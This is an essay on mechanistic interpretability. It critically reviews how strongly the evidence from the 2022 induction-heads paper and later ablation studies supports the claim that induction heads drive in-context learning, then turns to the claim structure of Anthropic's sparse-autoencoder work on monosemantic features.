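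*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measures in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens. These positions were picked "somewhat arbitrarily", but other choices led to the same conclusions. The measure leaves out improvement over the first 50 tokens, although large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, recalled on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was already about one nat better than a 13-million-parameter model at token 10, and about 1.2 nats better later on. "Most in-context learning" therefore means most of the improvement between tokens 50 and 500, not accuracy on tasks shown through examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape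 In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) later found that this accuracy depends more on other heads.

### The summary grid

Before presenting the arguments, the team summarised the evidence as follows:

| | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, Causal | Strong, Causal | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic |
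| Induction heads contribute the majority of it | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

The rows separate a safe claim from a risky one. An induction head by definition makes a repeated token more likely, and ordinary text is full of repetition, so it would be very surprising if these heads contributed nothing, as Olsson and colleagues point out. The claim that they contribute the majority could easily be false. The paper's main hypothesis is in the bottom right cell, the only one with only correlational evidence.

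The team then gave six arguments, each with its own smaller grid.

### Evidence from training

Argument 1 is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. The team trained 34 transformers, once each, and examined snapshots saved during training. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of this. More than 75% of the final in-context learning arose in the window, and the team remarked that one might "naively" attribute that share to induction heads.

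"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also explains why that would be naive. During the window, a model might first learn to combine heads from different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible besides induction heads. The constant score could hide later changes too. A model's predictions at token 50 keep improving during training, so the same drop of 0.4 nats then starts from a lower loss. That is probably harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms.

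The evidence is thinner for large models. The small models had 200 snapshots each, but the large ones had only 14 or 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. The window in which the changes occur also spans a doubling, so two changes at quite different points within it could fall between the same two snapshots and look simultaneous. The models were also not independent of one another, since all those trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order.

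"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the co-occurrence argument "Medium, Correlational" in all six cells of its table. The large models get the same grade as the small ones, even though the paper describes co-occurrence as weaker evidence when there are so few snapshots, as there were for the large models.

For Argument 2, they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In a model's first layer, the key for "Curie" contains nothing about the "Marie" before it, which is why an induction head normally needs help from an earlier layer. The team's "smeared key" models mix each key with the one before it:

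$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at the position of "Curie" is mostly the key of "Marie", so a head whose query matches "Marie" attends to the word after it, and one layer is enough for an induction head.

The team worked out what two rival hypotheses predicted. If induction heads are the main mechanism, the sudden improvement should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and perhaps come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. The one-layer model now improved suddenly, and the two-layer model did so earlier than it had without smeared keys.

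In both rows, the team graded the evidence from the smeared-key experiment "Medium, Interventional" for both kinds of small model and "Weak, Interventional" for large ones. The smeared-key models had only one or two layers, so the grade for large models is an extrapolation. The team cautioned that the experiment showed only a "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning and that large models might do more.

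### Evidence from individual heads

The team considered the ablations behind Argument 3 their strongest evidence by far. They ran each small model intact and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded attention held fixed. They did this more than 50,000 times across models, heads and snapshots. With attention fixed, the output of an attention-only model is essentially a sum of its heads' contributions, so it makes sense to measure each one separately. But the method doesn't measure an earlier head's effect on where an induction head attends, even though the two work as a pair.

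In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The claims that these heads account for "some" and for the "majority" of in-context learning are both graded "Strong, Causal". In small models with MLPs, the "some" claim keeps that grade, but the "majority" claim drops to "Medium, Causal". In these models, removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer even if the head had no real role in it. Conversely, a mechanism that uses two heads may keep working when it loses one, so neither head looks important.

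A few results didn't fit. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. The team argued that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to supply, so the score can rise when the model gets worse. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from the rest. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to undoing the sudden change in training. The team reported the last two results as unexplained curiosities and didn't say whether they affected the grades.

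The cells for large models are blank because the team had no ablations for its "full-scale" models. The team explained that the compute needed for a complete set of ablations grows roughly as $N^{1.33}$, where *N* is the number of parameters, because larger models have more heads and each run takes more compute. The full-scale series ranges from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so the compute increases about 10,000-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

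Argument 4 does concern large models. The team picked out three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head and looked at what else they did. One mostly copied repeated text. Another helped to translate between English, French and German. The team tested the third on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line began with a month or a colour and ended with an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. Attention spread evenly across the four types would have given about 25%.

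This is quite impressive for heads defined by their ability to repeat random tokens. But three selected heads only show what induction heads can do. They don't show how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. The team called the examples anecdotal and graded the argument "Plausibility", for large models only.

In Argument 5 the team reasoned from the mechanism. They had previously worked out from the weights how an induction head operates in a two-layer attention-only model. The only other candidates they found to explain the improvement in such a model were simple copying heads, but these also exist in one-layer models, where the improvement doesn't happen. They graded this evidence "Strong, Mechanistic" for "some" and "Weak, Mechanistic" for "majority".

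The grades in the other columns are harder to justify. For the "some" claim, small models with MLPs also get "Strong, Mechanistic" and large models get "Medium, Mechanistic", although the team said they were unable to reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLPs. These grades rest instead on the argument that the heads copy when tested and that copying must help when text repeats. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The team had seen signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2.

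Even in small attention-only models, the known mechanism was incomplete. Olsson and colleagues published comments alongside the paper from outside researchers, including Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His group replaced an induction head's attention with the simple textbook pattern, which avoided about 65% of the loss from ablating the head. Allowing the head to match two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%. The LessWrong forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the standard account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

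### From small models to large ones

Argument 6 is that whatever holds in small models probably holds in large ones. The team's measurements looked much the same across model sizes: all models with more than one layer went through the sudden change during training, formed induction heads and ended with a similar in-context learning score. If large models used a different mechanism, the team would have expected at least one of the measurements to show it.

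"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offers a possible answer. Induction heads are one kind of "composition head", a head that uses information written by earlier heads. Large models have many more heads, so they have room for kinds that small models don't. If all composition heads form in the same window of training, the other kinds could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do in models above a certain size. The snapshots would look the same, so Argument 1 can't rule this out, though ablating the induction heads in a large model might.

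The team gave Argument 6 the grade "Analogy", again only for large models. Nanda said on AXRP that he thought the argument was correct but "kind of cheating", and that it "doesn't deserve a number".

### Strongest argument or sum of the evidence?

The summary grid's heading says that it shows the "strongest argument for each" cell. A few lines later, the text describes the same grid as "the sum of the evidence from all six lines of reasoning". These are different rules. The grades for the "majority" row show which one the team used:

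| Argument | Small attention-only | Small with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Co-occurrence | Medium, Correlational | Medium, Correlational | Medium, Correlational |
| 2. Smeared keys | Medium, Interventional | Medium, Interventional | Weak, Interventional |
| 3. Ablation | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | – |
| 4. Abstract behaviour | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. Reverse engineering | Weak, Mechanistic | – | – |
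| 6. Extrapolation | – | – | Analogy |
| Summary | Strong, Causal | Medium, Causal | Medium, Correlational |

In every column, the summary grade is the highest grade in that column, including in the "some" row. For the "majority" claim in small models with MLPs, three separate arguments are graded "Medium", and the summary is still "Medium". Adding the arguments together could give the same result if the extra ones never added enough to reach the next grade, but the heading describes the grid better than the text does. The paper states no rule for ties. For "some" in large models, the summary lists both kinds of "Medium" evidence, correlational and mechanistic. For "some" in small models, causal and mechanistic evidence are both "Strong", but the summary lists only the causal evidence.

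The choice of rule can make a large difference to how much someone should believe. If *n* pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when hypothesis *H* is true and when it is false, each one multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E_1,\dots,E_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid H)}{P(E_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

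Suppose a reader starts out 20% confident that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models, which is odds of 1:4. Suppose also that the evidence in Argument 1 is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, that in Argument 2 twice as likely, and that in Arguments 4 and 6 one and a half times as likely each. Argument 1, the strongest, would alone raise the odds to 4:4, or 50%. All four together would raise them to 18:4, or 82%.

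The higher figure is right only if the arguments don't share the same weaknesses. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, a paper on combining evidence about the causes of disease, recommends comparing approaches that address the same causal question but have different, unrelated main sources of bias. The four arguments for large models only partly meet these conditions. Arguments 1 and 6 would both be undermined if other composition heads formed at the same time as induction heads. Argument 4 addresses a different question, since it concerns what some heads can do rather than their share of the total.

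Argument 2, the smeared-key experiment, is the most independent of the arguments. Nanda told AXRP that readers should ask how correlated the arguments are, and he valued this experiment because it doesn't depend on labelling certain heads as induction heads and then measuring their importance. But it involved only very small models, so it is the least relevant evidence for the claim about large models.

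Published arguments may also be a biased sample. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, said that he rarely saw papers in which three lines of evidence supported a claim and a fourth ruled it out. Nanda replied that researchers usually explore until they are fairly convinced, then work to confirm the result. If so, they tend to revise or drop a claim that fails an early test before writing it up, and six agreeing arguments are weaker evidence than six passed tests that the researchers had committed to in advance.

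A critic also needs to know how the arguments combine into a grade. If the strongest argument sets the grade, discrediting Argument 1 would lower the large-model "majority" grade to "Weak, Interventional", while discrediting Argument 6 would change nothing. If the grade reflects the sum of the arguments, discrediting either one would matter.

### Grades without definitions

Olsson and colleagues never define "strong", "medium" or "weak". They also don't explain how "interventional" evidence differs from "causal" evidence, though they seem to use "interventional" for changing the architecture before training and "causal" for ablating heads in a trained model. "Plausibility" and "analogy" have no strength attached, so readers can't tell whether they rank above or below "weak".

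The paper's prose sometimes differs from its grades. The team says it can make "a strong case" that induction heads play some role in all models, but grades the evidence for that claim in large models "Medium". They also call the combined evidence "relatively strong, though not conclusive", while the grade for the main hypothesis is "Medium, Correlational". Because the paper doesn't define "strong", the prose and the grades don't strictly contradict each other.

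Medicine has a more explicit system, called GRADE. *Dietary Patterns Associated With Anti-inflammatory Effects*, a review of earlier reviews, shows how it works. Evidence from intervention trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies at "low", and reviewers lower the grade for specified faults such as imprecise or inconsistent results. The top grade includes a prediction: "Further research is unlikely to change the conclusion." If later research overturned many conclusions with that grade, this would show that the reviewers had been too generous.

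Under that rule, the co-occurrence of induction heads and in-context learning would start at "low". Olsson and colleagues could fairly object that correlations from training runs deserve more credit because training runs are much better controlled than people's diets, but they would need to say how much more. They had few standards to borrow from their own field. A paper on *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing interpretations of networks, criticized interpretability researchers for relying on ad hoc ways of judging explanations, and gave the six lines of evidence for induction heads as one of its examples.

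### What the grid offers a critic

The team published a case they considered circumstantial because they thought later work could build on it. They also expected indirect evidence of this kind to become common in interpretability, so they wanted "to establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive". The grid supports that aim by showing where the evidence is stronger or weaker.

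A reader who doubts the main hypothesis can see from the grid that its weak point is the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in large models. The blank cells under Argument 3 show which experiment is missing. That experiment could require far less work than a complete set of ablations, because a critic could remove only the induction heads, all at once, from a fully trained model. The grid also separates the claims, so if induction heads turned out to contribute only a fifth of in-context learning in large models, one cell would be wrong and the other five could stand. The three claims in *Zoom In* were less specific.

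The boundaries between the columns are less clear than they look, because the team never says how big a "large" model is. Their full-scale series begins with a model of only 13 million parameters, and its six-layer model has the same width and number of attention heads per layer as the largest of the small models. A critic who tested a mid-sized model wouldn't know which column the result belonged in.

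A larger gap is that no cell includes a result that would change its grade. Suppose another team removed every induction head from a seven-billion-parameter model and the score fell from 0.4 nats to 0.22. That 45% loss would be evidence against "majority". Yet "Medium, Correlational" would still fairly describe the 2022 evidence, because it grades the experiments rather than the likelihood that the claim is true. The original team could also reply that the remaining heads had compensated for the missing ones, and the grid has no rule for whether that defence is allowed.

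The word "majority" at least implies a threshold of one half, but the clearest condition for failure is in Argument 2. There, the team wrote that an improvement in two stages would suggest that induction heads were only one of several major contributors. Researchers can check for that in a larger model with smeared keys without a definition of "medium".

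## How the graded claims about induction heads fared

Most of the main follow-up studies removed heads from trained models, and none used smeared keys. The models ranged from a two-layer network to one with 66 billion parameters. The earliest study examined how an induction head works. Olsson and colleagues had graded some of their evidence on that question "Strong, Mechanistic".

### Does the standard mechanism explain the heads?

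Later in 2022, Redwood Research published *causal scrubbing*, a way to measure how much of a model's performance a proposed mechanism explains. Any proposed mechanism implies that some information doesn't matter. On the standard account of an induction head, the query depends only on the current token, and the key at each earlier position depends only on a first-layer head's record of the token before it. The value, which is the content the head passes on, depends only on the token the head attends to. If this is right, the model should predict just as well when researchers replace everything else that feeds into the query, key and value with the corresponding activations from another, randomly chosen text. They make all these replacements at once. The replacement activations are realistic but carry no information about the original text, whereas setting an output to zero can push a network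 into a state it never normally enters.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tried this on an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They measured the loss only after tokens for which copying tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When its two induction heads processed a random other text, the loss rose to 0.213. For a hypothesis that leaves the model with loss *L*, the team reported the share of this gap that the model recovers:

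$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The standard account recovered 35% (a loss of about 0.194). When the team tested its three parts separately, the claim about the value recovered 90%, the key claim 79%, and the query claim only 51%.

The team then let more information through. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way, and allowing for the average change raised the figure to 62%. Letting the induction heads' attention depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Leaving four first-layer heads untouched raised it to 91%, but that hypothesis explained little about what those heads do. Three of them mostly attend to copies of the current token, so the team tested the more specific claim that attending only to the current token would work just as well. This recovered 86%, and adding a rule for special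 cases such as quotation marks and the word "a" brought it to 89%.

None of this lowers a grade in the 2022 summary grid. The rise from 0.160 to 0.213 confirms that induction heads contribute something in a small attention-only model, and Olsson and colleagues had defined the heads by their behaviour, so a head with a messier mechanism still counts. The result does expose a problem with the "Strong, Mechanistic" grade, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the known mechanism was nearly complete. Some of the 2022 authors evidently didn't think so. The Redwood team described the experiment to them and asked how much of the loss the standard account would recover. Their guesses were roughly right, and publishing an estimate such as "about a third" would have given readers more information than the word "strong".

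Percentages can be hard to interpret too. Some months later, a member of the team commented that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what these numbers meant. They could no longer say whether a score of 50% meant an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later added that few researchers had built on it, partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

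### Do induction heads matter in large models?

The 2022 grid had no ablation results for large models. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) studied OPT-66B, a much larger model than any in the original paper, with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They estimated how much each head mattered for 14 tasks, mainly question answering and commonsense reasoning, and removed the least important heads first, 10% at a time. Average accuracy barely changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

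Bansal and colleagues also scored every head for prefix matching, the tendency to attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. Removing the least important 20% of heads reduced the model's total prefix-matching score only slightly, and the score fell steeply only after 40%. The heads that mattered for the tasks therefore overlapped with the induction heads. Bansal and colleagues wrote that this reinforced the 2022 arguments, but their limitations section disclaimed any causal link. They were right to do so, since they never removed the induction heads by themselves. Their result adds correlational evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models, but it doesn't show whether they account for the majority of it.

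The direct experiment came a year later. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, took two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a new string of letters alternated, as "Q A Q A" does. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would score 50%:

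| Heads ablated | Accuracy without induction heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 1% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| 3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |

The heads also mattered when copying a whole example couldn't help. In another task, the model labelled pairs of words by their categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal, and no example had the same word in the same position as the question. Ablating the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while ablating random heads cut it only to 98.3%. On ordinary language tasks, the models without induction heads gained little from examples.

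Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Doing this to 3% of heads reduced accuracy on the alternating letters to 58.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern rather than anything else the heads did.

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks shown through examples, whereas every grade in the 2022 grid is about how far the loss falls along a text. They pointed out this difference themselves. Their result therefore doesn't supply the causal evidence that the large-model column lacked. Even a large drop in few-shot accuracy can't establish that induction heads account for a majority of the fall in loss.

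### A rival explanation for few-shot learning

Many few-shot tasks require more than copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. The answer, Cairo, isn't in the prompt, so the model has to work out that the task is to name capitals and then recall Egypt's from training.

In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers found that certain attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a "function vector". When the researchers extracted this vector and added it to the model's activations, the model could often do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

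To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output of a head *a* with its average output $\bar{a}$ on correct prompts for the same task, and checked how much more probable the correct answer *y* became:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

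The function-vector heads were the top 2% of heads by function-vector score, and the induction heads were the top 2% on an attention test with repeated random tokens. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads.

This correlation can confound an ablation experiment. A researcher who removes the top 10% or 20% of heads by induction score will also remove many function-vector heads, and may then attribute the damage to the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt saw damage when they ablated heads this way, as Crosbie and Shutova had. They then repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

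The study removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it sharply, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

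The exclusions are not fully neutral, because they keep heads that score high on both tests from being ablated. The 2022 hypothesis would lead one to expect such heads, since it included heads that match loosely similar patterns and predicted that heads which copy random tokens would also do more abstract work. Olsson and colleagues had noted that induction behaviour comes in degrees, but they set no cutoff that would decide whether a head at the 92nd percentile counts. Yin and Steinhardt can reply that function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still matter a great deal. That is strong evidence that few-shot learning involves something besides the clearest induction heads, though it doesn't settle what to call the heads in between.

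### Why this did not simply refute the 2022 claim

Yin and Steinhardt also used the original measure for their ablations with exclusions. This measure is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which they averaged over 10,000 texts. In models above 345 million parameters, the order reversed, and removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The margin shrank as models grew, so it is unclear whether induction heads would still have the larger effect in models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

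An invented example shows how the two measures can give such different results. Suppose an intact model's loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. Removing function-vector heads adds 0.5 to the loss at both positions, so predictions are much worse but the difference is still 0.4. Removing induction heads adds 0.1 at token 50 and 0.3 at token 500, which does less harm overall but reduces the difference to 0.2. The 2022 measure therefore detects components whose contribution grows along the text, but not those that help equally from early on.

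Real models behave somewhat like this. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters: a conventional one, one that grew during training by having its layers duplicated, and one that used a block of layers twice. The paper followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure and found the same reversal in all three. It also measured the damage at each position in the text after removing 9% of heads. The damage from losing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Function-vector heads still mattered more for later tokens in the conventional model, but induction heads overtook them in the other two.

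The claim that induction heads contribute *some* of the falling loss in large models now has the causal support it lacked in 2022. The claim that they contribute the majority is still open. In these experiments, induction heads contributed more than function-vector heads, but the experiments did not test whether they contribute more than half of the falling loss.

Measurements taken during the training of the Pythia models suggest how the 2022 evidence could have been sound but misleading about few-shot learning. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training, while accuracy kept improving. Someone who looked only at the early period would see induction heads and few-shot learning emerge together. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their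 case was stronger for that period than for the end of training, but the grid did not separate the two.

### Other results since 2025

Two more studies support a causal role for induction heads in copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated all the induction heads in three models and tested them on predicting synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating random heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports an ablation of just the strongest induction head in small open models. In the smallest, Pythia 70M, this reduced a copying score by 1.41, but ablating the MLP block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits are causally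 involved, and explicitly does not claim that attention matters more than the MLP. Both studies used artificial sequences that reward copying, so neither can show what share of ordinary in-context learning the heads account for.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) raise a harder problem in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They found that "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words or names, work alongside the familiar heads that copy single tokens. The concept-level heads handle tasks such as translating a word. When they ablated the token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

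The 2022 paper had suggested that the same heads do both kinds of work, with a translation head as one of its three examples. That head was already an odd case because it scored only 0.20 on the paper's copying test, while the head that copied text literally scored 0.89. Whether Feucht and colleagues' finding supports the broad hypothesis again depends on the definition of an induction head, which the claim's grade doesn't help settle. The finding favours the hypothesis if concept-level heads count, but favours a rival if only heads that copy random tokens count, as the 2022 definition requires.

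### Did the trouble appear where the grade was weakest?

The table shows the grades next to the later results. A dash means that none of these studies tested the claim with that kind of measure.

| Claim in the 2022 grid | Grade | Later tests of falling loss | Later tests of tasks or synthetic copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some, small attention-only | Strong, Causal | Supported | – |
| Majority, small attention-only | Strong, Causal | – | – |
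| Some, small with MLPs | Strong, Causal | Unclear | Supported for copying |
| Majority, small with MLPs | Medium, Causal | Unclear | Unclear, since an MLP block can matter more than the top head |
| Some, large | Medium, Correlational & Mechanistic | Supported | Supported for copying, disputed for few-shot accuracy |
| Majority, large | Medium, Correlational | Open | Contradicted for few-shot accuracy above a billion parameters |

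The most serious problems are in the bottom row, the only one with purely correlational evidence. That pattern fits the grades, but researchers mostly tested large models, because those are the ones people use, so they were most likely to find problems there whatever the grades were. None of these studies retested the majority claim for small attention-only models, which is partly why its "strong" grade still stands.

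One result may also count against the "Strong, Causal" grade for small models with MLPs. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads had no significant effect on loss beyond that of removing random heads. But Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time and kept attention fixed, while Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of heads at once, or nearly ten in a model with 48. Removing that many random heads may do so much damage that it hardly matters which heads are chosen. It is also unclear whether Pythia 70M counts as small, because the grid's column boundaries are vague.

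The main problem was that "in-context learning" has two meanings, and readers could not have learned this from the grades. The grid covered different sizes of claim and types of model, but it used the same measure throughout, so it had no cell for few-shot accuracy. If the team had added a cell for the claim that induction heads account for most few-shot learning in large models, their only direct evidence would have been the three selected heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, which they graded "Plausibility". Readers would have been much more careful if they had seen that grade next to "few-shot".

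Olsson and colleagues did warn readers, stating which meaning of "in-context learning" they had chosen and that other researchers paid more attention to few-shot learning. They also wrote that falling loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, which gave readers some reason to think the choice wouldn't matter much. To avoid the confusion, Yin and Steinhardt call the 2022 measure "token-loss difference" instead of an in-context learning score.

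### What later papers kept

Some later papers kept the original paper's caution but left out its confidence grades. Crosbie and Shutova wrote that Olsson and colleagues gave "initial evidence" that induction heads might be an underlying mechanism, and explained that the evidence concerned falling loss. Bansal and colleagues called this idea a hypothesis.

Other papers made the claim sound more certain. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues (2022) with showing that ablating the heads "wipes out most in-context learning". That is a fair description of the small attention-only models, but the sentence isn't limited to them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) says that Olsson and colleagues "maintain" that induction heads are primarily responsible for in-context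 learning in language models, though they had called this a hypothesis supported by a circumstantial case.

Yin and Steinhardt describe the 2022 paper's claim as broader than it was and its evidence as narrower. They present induction heads as the "prevailing view" of few-shot learning and cite the 2022 paper for this, although they explain a page later that the paper used a different measure. They also say that its initial evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers, but the 2022 team also studied larger models and models with MLPs.

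None of these descriptions repeats a grade. The grid's column headings alone would have supplied the missing limit on the ablations and corrected the claim about one to three layers, but the grid could not have corrected the confusion about few-shot learning.

### Four findings and a conjecture

Yin and Steinhardt included their own table, with a simpler scheme than the 2022 grid. A tick marks a finding that their experiments directly show, and a tilde (~) marks a conjecture that the results suggest.

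| Finding, slightly reworded | Mark |
|---|---|
| Induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct | Shown |
| Their induction and function-vector scores are correlated | Shown |
| Ablating function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads | Shown |
| Some function-vector heads evolve from induction heads during training | Shown |
| Function-vector heads carry out more complex or abstract computations | Conjecture |

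This scheme gives readers less information about the evidence. It doesn't separate correlation from intervention or small models from large ones, and its ticks don't show whether one finding has better support than another. But the findings are worded more precisely. The third specifies the intervention, the comparison and the measure, so a model in which ablating induction heads reduces few-shot accuracy more would count against it. The claim held in all three models in the 2026 study of depth growth and looping.

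Two levels are too few for the fourth finding. Yin and Steinhardt observed that some heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The claim that these heads "evolved" is an interpretation of that pattern. They also consider another interpretation, in which the heads keep doing induction alongside other work and only their scores change. They give good reasons for preferring the first interpretation, including that function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter. But they discuss both as conjectures, while the table gives the finding the same tick as the measured correlation between scores.

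The rest of the paper is also worded less precisely. The heading above the ablation results is "Function vector heads drive in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt had said they would use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy, but a reader who skipped that passage and remembered the 2022 definition would take the heading as a claim about falling loss. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in the same experiments, except in the smaller models.

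## Claim lists and informal notes in Anthropic's later interpretability work

Olsson and colleagues had graded the evidence for several versions of one hypothesis about induction heads. The following year another team at Anthropic, again including Chris Olah, took a different approach. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made a list of five claims and tried to establish all of them for each feature they studied closely:

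1. Specificity: when the feature is active, the context it supposedly detects is usually present.
2. Sensitivity: when that context is present, the feature is usually active.
3. Downstream effect: the feature causes appropriate behaviour.
4. No matching neuron: the feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Universality: the same method finds a similar feature in a different model.

The features came from a tiny language model with one layer, whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team wanted units that were more "monosemantic", meaning that each responds to one kind of thing, so they trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

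$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active feature *i* is. Training penalises both the approximation error and the sum of the feature activations (an "L1" penalty), so only a few features are active at a time. The run the team studied most had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

### Five measurements of one feature

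One of these features responds to Arabic script. To measure its specificity, the team needed an independent way to recognise Arabic script, and they used a score that compares how likely a string *s* is in Arabic text and in the training data as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Strong activations affect the model's predictions more, so the team considered them the most important to get right.

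Sensitivity was harder to establish. In a random sample of text, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those tokens. When the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the first feature usually fires only on the second token. The team reported a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens.

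That number measures specificity and sensitivity together, so it can't show how often the feature misses Arabic text. If the feature and the score were both simple yes-or-no signals for something this rare, their correlation would be roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

and a correlation of 0.74 with a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. The real signals vary in strength, so this is only a rough guide. But a reader who saw only the 0.74 couldn't tell a feature that misses a third of Arabic text from one that catches all of it and also fires on a lot of other text.

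To test the feature's downstream effect, the team set it to zero and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, while the prediction of a full stop improved. They also held features at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched their interpretation of the features. This is good evidence because the autoencoder is trained without information about what the model does with the activations. If a feature only reflected patterns in the data, there would be no particular reason to expect it to produce the right output.

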